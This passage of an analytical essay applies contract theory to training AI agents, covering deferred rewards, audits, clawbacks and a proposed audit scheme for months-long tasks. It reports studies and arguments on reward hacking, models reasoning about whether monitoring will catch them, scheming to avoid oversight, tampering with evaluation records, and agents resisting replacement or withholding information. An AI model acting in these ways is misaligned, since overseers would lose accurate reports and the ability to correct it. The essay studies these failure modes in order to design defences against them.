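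| Control of the measurement | Hiding bad results defeats late settlement | A developer can log and restrict far more than an employer can | In favour of training, until the agent finds a way around the restrictions |

### Waiting has a different cost

An employer who defers pay has to compensate an impatient employee for waiting. A developer who delays a model's reward doesn't have this cost, because the model has no living expenses and the developer chooses how heavily training discounts late rewards.

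One of the employer's remedies doesn't carry over to trained agents. An employer with weak early evidence can sometimes settle sooner by offering a bigger bonus. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten doesn't make the evidence any clearer, and under standard GRPO it doesn't change the training update, because the method divides by the spread of rewards in the group.

A developer can run more attempts instead of waiting longer. In the earlier contractor example, hidden faults appear at 5% a year in careful work and 30% a year in careless work. Telling the two apart by two standard errors takes about 22 jobs of each kind if they are checked after a year, 90 after three months or 270 after one month. A client with one contractor has to wait, but a developer who can run several hundred attempts at once may do better by checking them all after a month.

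Checking many attempts early works only if early faults are a fair guide to later ones. If careless work shows no more faults than careful work until month six, checking a thousand attempts after one month won't distinguish the two.

### When the old version is gone

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) applies contract theory to personal AI agents that keep their memory and duties for months. In the model, an agent sustains effort only if it gives enough weight to its future with the same user, and replacing the agent sets that weight to zero. Su proposes making the agent's computing budget and permissions depend on its verified record, which would give it something to lose.

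If the developer has stored an attempt, a late result can still train the model's successor, so ordinary training doesn't need the old version to care about its future. An employer, by contrast, can't improve a new executive's habits by adjusting the previous executive's pay. The late result becomes less useful as the two versions diverge. If the successor comes from a different base model, the result may be more useful for correcting the grader than for training the model directly.

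Su's experiment also gives reason to doubt that promises motivate current models. In 240 runs with two models, adding incentive language to the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Allocating more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows that extra resources help, not that the models worked harder to earn them. The results on long relationships come from a simulation that specifies how agents respond to incentives.

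Giving an agent something to lose may also give it a reason to resist replacement, a risk that Su says the design must limit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly warn that an advanced agent might withhold information to keep its current reward if it expects people to rewrite it.

### Early rewards and unmeasured work

A provider paid in stages can profit from placing someone in a job that lasts two weeks, much as the simulated cyclist earned rewards by riding in circles. The payer could demand the early payment back when the job ended, but a small charity would already have spent it. A developer can cancel an agent's early rewards without this problem, and potential-based shaping does so automatically.

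Another option is to approve individual actions instead of paying for results. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* traces this idea to work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in the 2010s. He hoped to build agents that would do only what their human supervisors would want, which would rule out lying to them. A government that had to approve every phone call by a job-training centre would need almost as many staff as the centre. Approving an agent's actions is more practical if another model does most of the reviewing, but the reviewer's score is then a proxy too.

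Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about unmeasured work carries over directly to trained agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply it to self-driving cars, where speed is easy to reward but letting other drivers merge is not. A developer may get better driving overall by rewarding speed less strongly.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put this into a formula. Let w be the true value of some quality, r its reward in the evaluation, and λ the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if the quality were worth

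λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent divides its effort between two equally valuable qualities, each of which rises with the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation rewards only one of them, at its true value. Let λ be the weight on the evaluation in the agent's reward, with the remaining weight on the true value of both qualities. The unmeasured quality then gets 50% of the effort when λ is 0, 20% when λ is 0.5, and about 1% when λ is 0.9.

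Wang and Huang expect this problem to grow as agents use more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 40 tools form 780, and many pairs can go wrong in their own way. If developers add checks only in proportion to the number of tools, the share of possible problems they cover will shrink. This assumes that each problem needs its own check, but a late outcome can reflect many problems at once. Software that has run for 90 days without trouble has probably handled most of the interactions that matter, even if nobody tested them separately.

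### Can a late penalty deter a model?

A clawback can stop an executive from falsifying accounts in the first place, whereas a training penalty makes a behaviour less likely only after someone has caught the model doing it. However, the developer can always impose the penalty and can make it as large as they like.

That suggests a cheap approach of rare checks with severe penalties. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study it with one model that does the work and another that decides whether to audit it. Suppose the worker gains Ω from misbehaving and loses L if an audit catches it. Good behaviour pays when

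p × L > Ω,

where p is the chance of an audit. But the auditor also learns from rewards. As misbehaviour becomes rarer, audits find less, and an auditor that pays a cost for each check learns to check less often. Where the two incentives balance, the share of good work is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

The worker's penalty doesn't appear in this formula. At that balance point, doubling the penalty halves the amount of auditing but doesn't change the worker's behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust both models' rewards during training. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut coding hallucinations by up to 52% compared with the best alternative. A developer could also set a fixed audit rate so that the auditor can't cut back.

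Standard GRPO causes another problem because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight hacks the reward, and the other seven all earn the same lower reward. The hack's advantage is +2.65 if nobody audits it and −2.65 if an audit catches it, however large the penalty. If audits catch 10% of hacks, the average advantage is about +2.1, so training reinforces hacking. Without that division, the size of the penalty matters again, but learning from rare penalties is slow. If audits catch 10% of hacks and the expected penalty is twice the gain, the model has to hack about 140 times before the average loss reaches two standard errors. If audits catch only 1%, it has to hack about 1,600 times.

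A model that reasons about how it will be graded might refrain from breaking a rule even if it has never been caught. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that its o3 model reasoned more about rewards and monitoring as training went on, before any safety training. In one test, the model had instructions not to write code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone could tell if it did, concluded that they could, and decided to comply.

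In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such beliefs change behaviour. They trained copies of o3 checkpoints on invented documents about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

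Expecting a penalty could therefore strongly influence some models. But these checkpoints had no safety training, and the experiment had no delay, so we don't know whether expecting an audit in 90 days would have the same effect. A model that behaves well only because it expects an audit may also stop when it thinks nobody is checking. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it started.

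Knowing about oversight can also encourage an agent to hide misbehavior. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring if an agent has conflicting goals, private information and knowledge of the oversight. Telling a model about an audit could deter it from misbehaving or help it avoid getting caught.

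### Who controls the record?

Developers can protect the record better than the government could when job-training centres chose their own measurement dates. They can log everything an agent does and keep the log where the agent can't alter it, whereas no employer can record every conversation a manager has. In Thaman's benchmark, restricting access to files and tightening checks prevented most of the cheating.

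A more capable agent may find exploits that the developer missed. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, agents will gain more by damaging the evaluation than by gaming it from within. Their analysis is partial, but if they are right, safeguards that work on today's models may fail on later ones.

The company that sells the agent may also prefer a clean record, so a buyer shouldn't rely on the company to measure its own results.

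### A model hasn't agreed to a contract

Unlike a person, who can negotiate or refuse a contract, a model can't refuse its reward function, and the developer decides what to train it to pursue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves raise the objection that a model may therefore not need incentives. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

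Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, suggest that a model implicitly accepts or rejects a contract, and that rejection shows up as a failure to learn the desired behaviour. This takes the comparison with human contracts too far, because a model that fails to learn may have had too few successes to learn from.

A better reply, from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, is that the reward a designer writes down differs from what people want, and training favours behaviour that scores well on the written version. That creates a conflict even if the model has no desires. Agarwal and colleagues likewise say a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes it more likely. Wang and Huang add that economists often describe people as if they were maximising something and judge the description by its predictions. Researchers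 could test whether such a description fits a model by checking whether its choices under different budgets are consistent with maximising any single objective.

The warning that people neglect unmeasured work carries over to trained agents more readily than the lessons about deferred pay and clawbacks. It requires only that behaviour shifts towards whatever earns reward, which is what training does. Deferred pay requires an agent that values future income, and a clawback deters only an agent that foresees the loss. A developer would need separate evidence that a particular model does either.

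Sometimes the buyer also has a contract with a company that provides the trained agent. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) distinguishes research that treats the model as the agent from research that treats the service provider as the agent. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chooses which model to run and how much computing to use, while the buyer sees only the finished work. In practice, the company selling the service often makes those choices. It can wait for payment, agree to a clawback and change how it trains the model. Late settlement therefore gives the company a reason to train for lasting results, whether or not the model understands the contract.

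### A proposal for months-long tasks

A developer could combine step review, late audits and random sampling, though nobody appears to have tested the whole combination. Suppose a hypothetical agent maintains a company's billing software for six months and makes 2,000 changes.

A reviewer scores each change before it goes live, without seeing its results, and that score is the only reward the agent gets for the change in training. The reviewer should be wary of the agent's explanations. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent argue for its actions can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

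Ninety days after a change, an outside auditor checks whether it has held up. The auditor earns the same fee whatever the finding and works from records that the agent can't alter, such as server logs copied to a separate system and complaints that customers send directly to the auditor.

After the work is finished, the developer randomly selects 5% of the 2,000 changes for audit. At $200 per audit, this costs $20,000, compared with $400,000 for auditing every change. If 12 of the 100 audited changes have failed, the estimated failure rate is 12%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If an agent tampers with one change, there is a 95% chance that the change won't be audited, but if it tampers with 60, the chance that none of them will be audited is less than 5%. The developer can audit risky changes more often, as long as every change has some chance of being selected.

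The developer should use the audits to correct the reviewer rather than to reward the agent, because using audit results as rewards could bring back multi-step hacking. If a kind of change scores well but later fails, the reviewer should score similar changes lower. The first audits arrive in month four, early enough to improve the reviews for the rest of the task.

Outcomes would still influence the agent indirectly. If the agent can fool the auditor, the reviewer will learn to approve whatever fooled the auditor. More audits won't fix that, so protecting the records matters more than auditing a larger sample.

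| Part of the scheme | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Step review with a short optimisation horizon | Prevented multi-step hacks in two-step language tasks and a small grid, but a learned reviewer lost most of the useful performance |
| Learning from late outcomes | Worked for forecasts of events that the model could not influence |
| Keeping records out of the agent's reach | Restricting files and tightening checks reduced cheating on short tasks |
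| A separate auditor | Reduced errors in short coding tasks, with immediate audits |
| Random selection of late audits | Untested on long agent tasks, though Courty and Marschke proposed random measurement dates for job training |
| Using late audits to correct the reviewer | Untested, though a method that corrects quick grades with slower ones worked on a tiny problem |

The audits cover only changes that the reviewer allowed. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a good but unusual change, it never goes live, and nobody discovers the mistake. To catch such mistakes, the developer could randomly select a few rejected changes whose failure would do little harm, let them through, and audit them as well.
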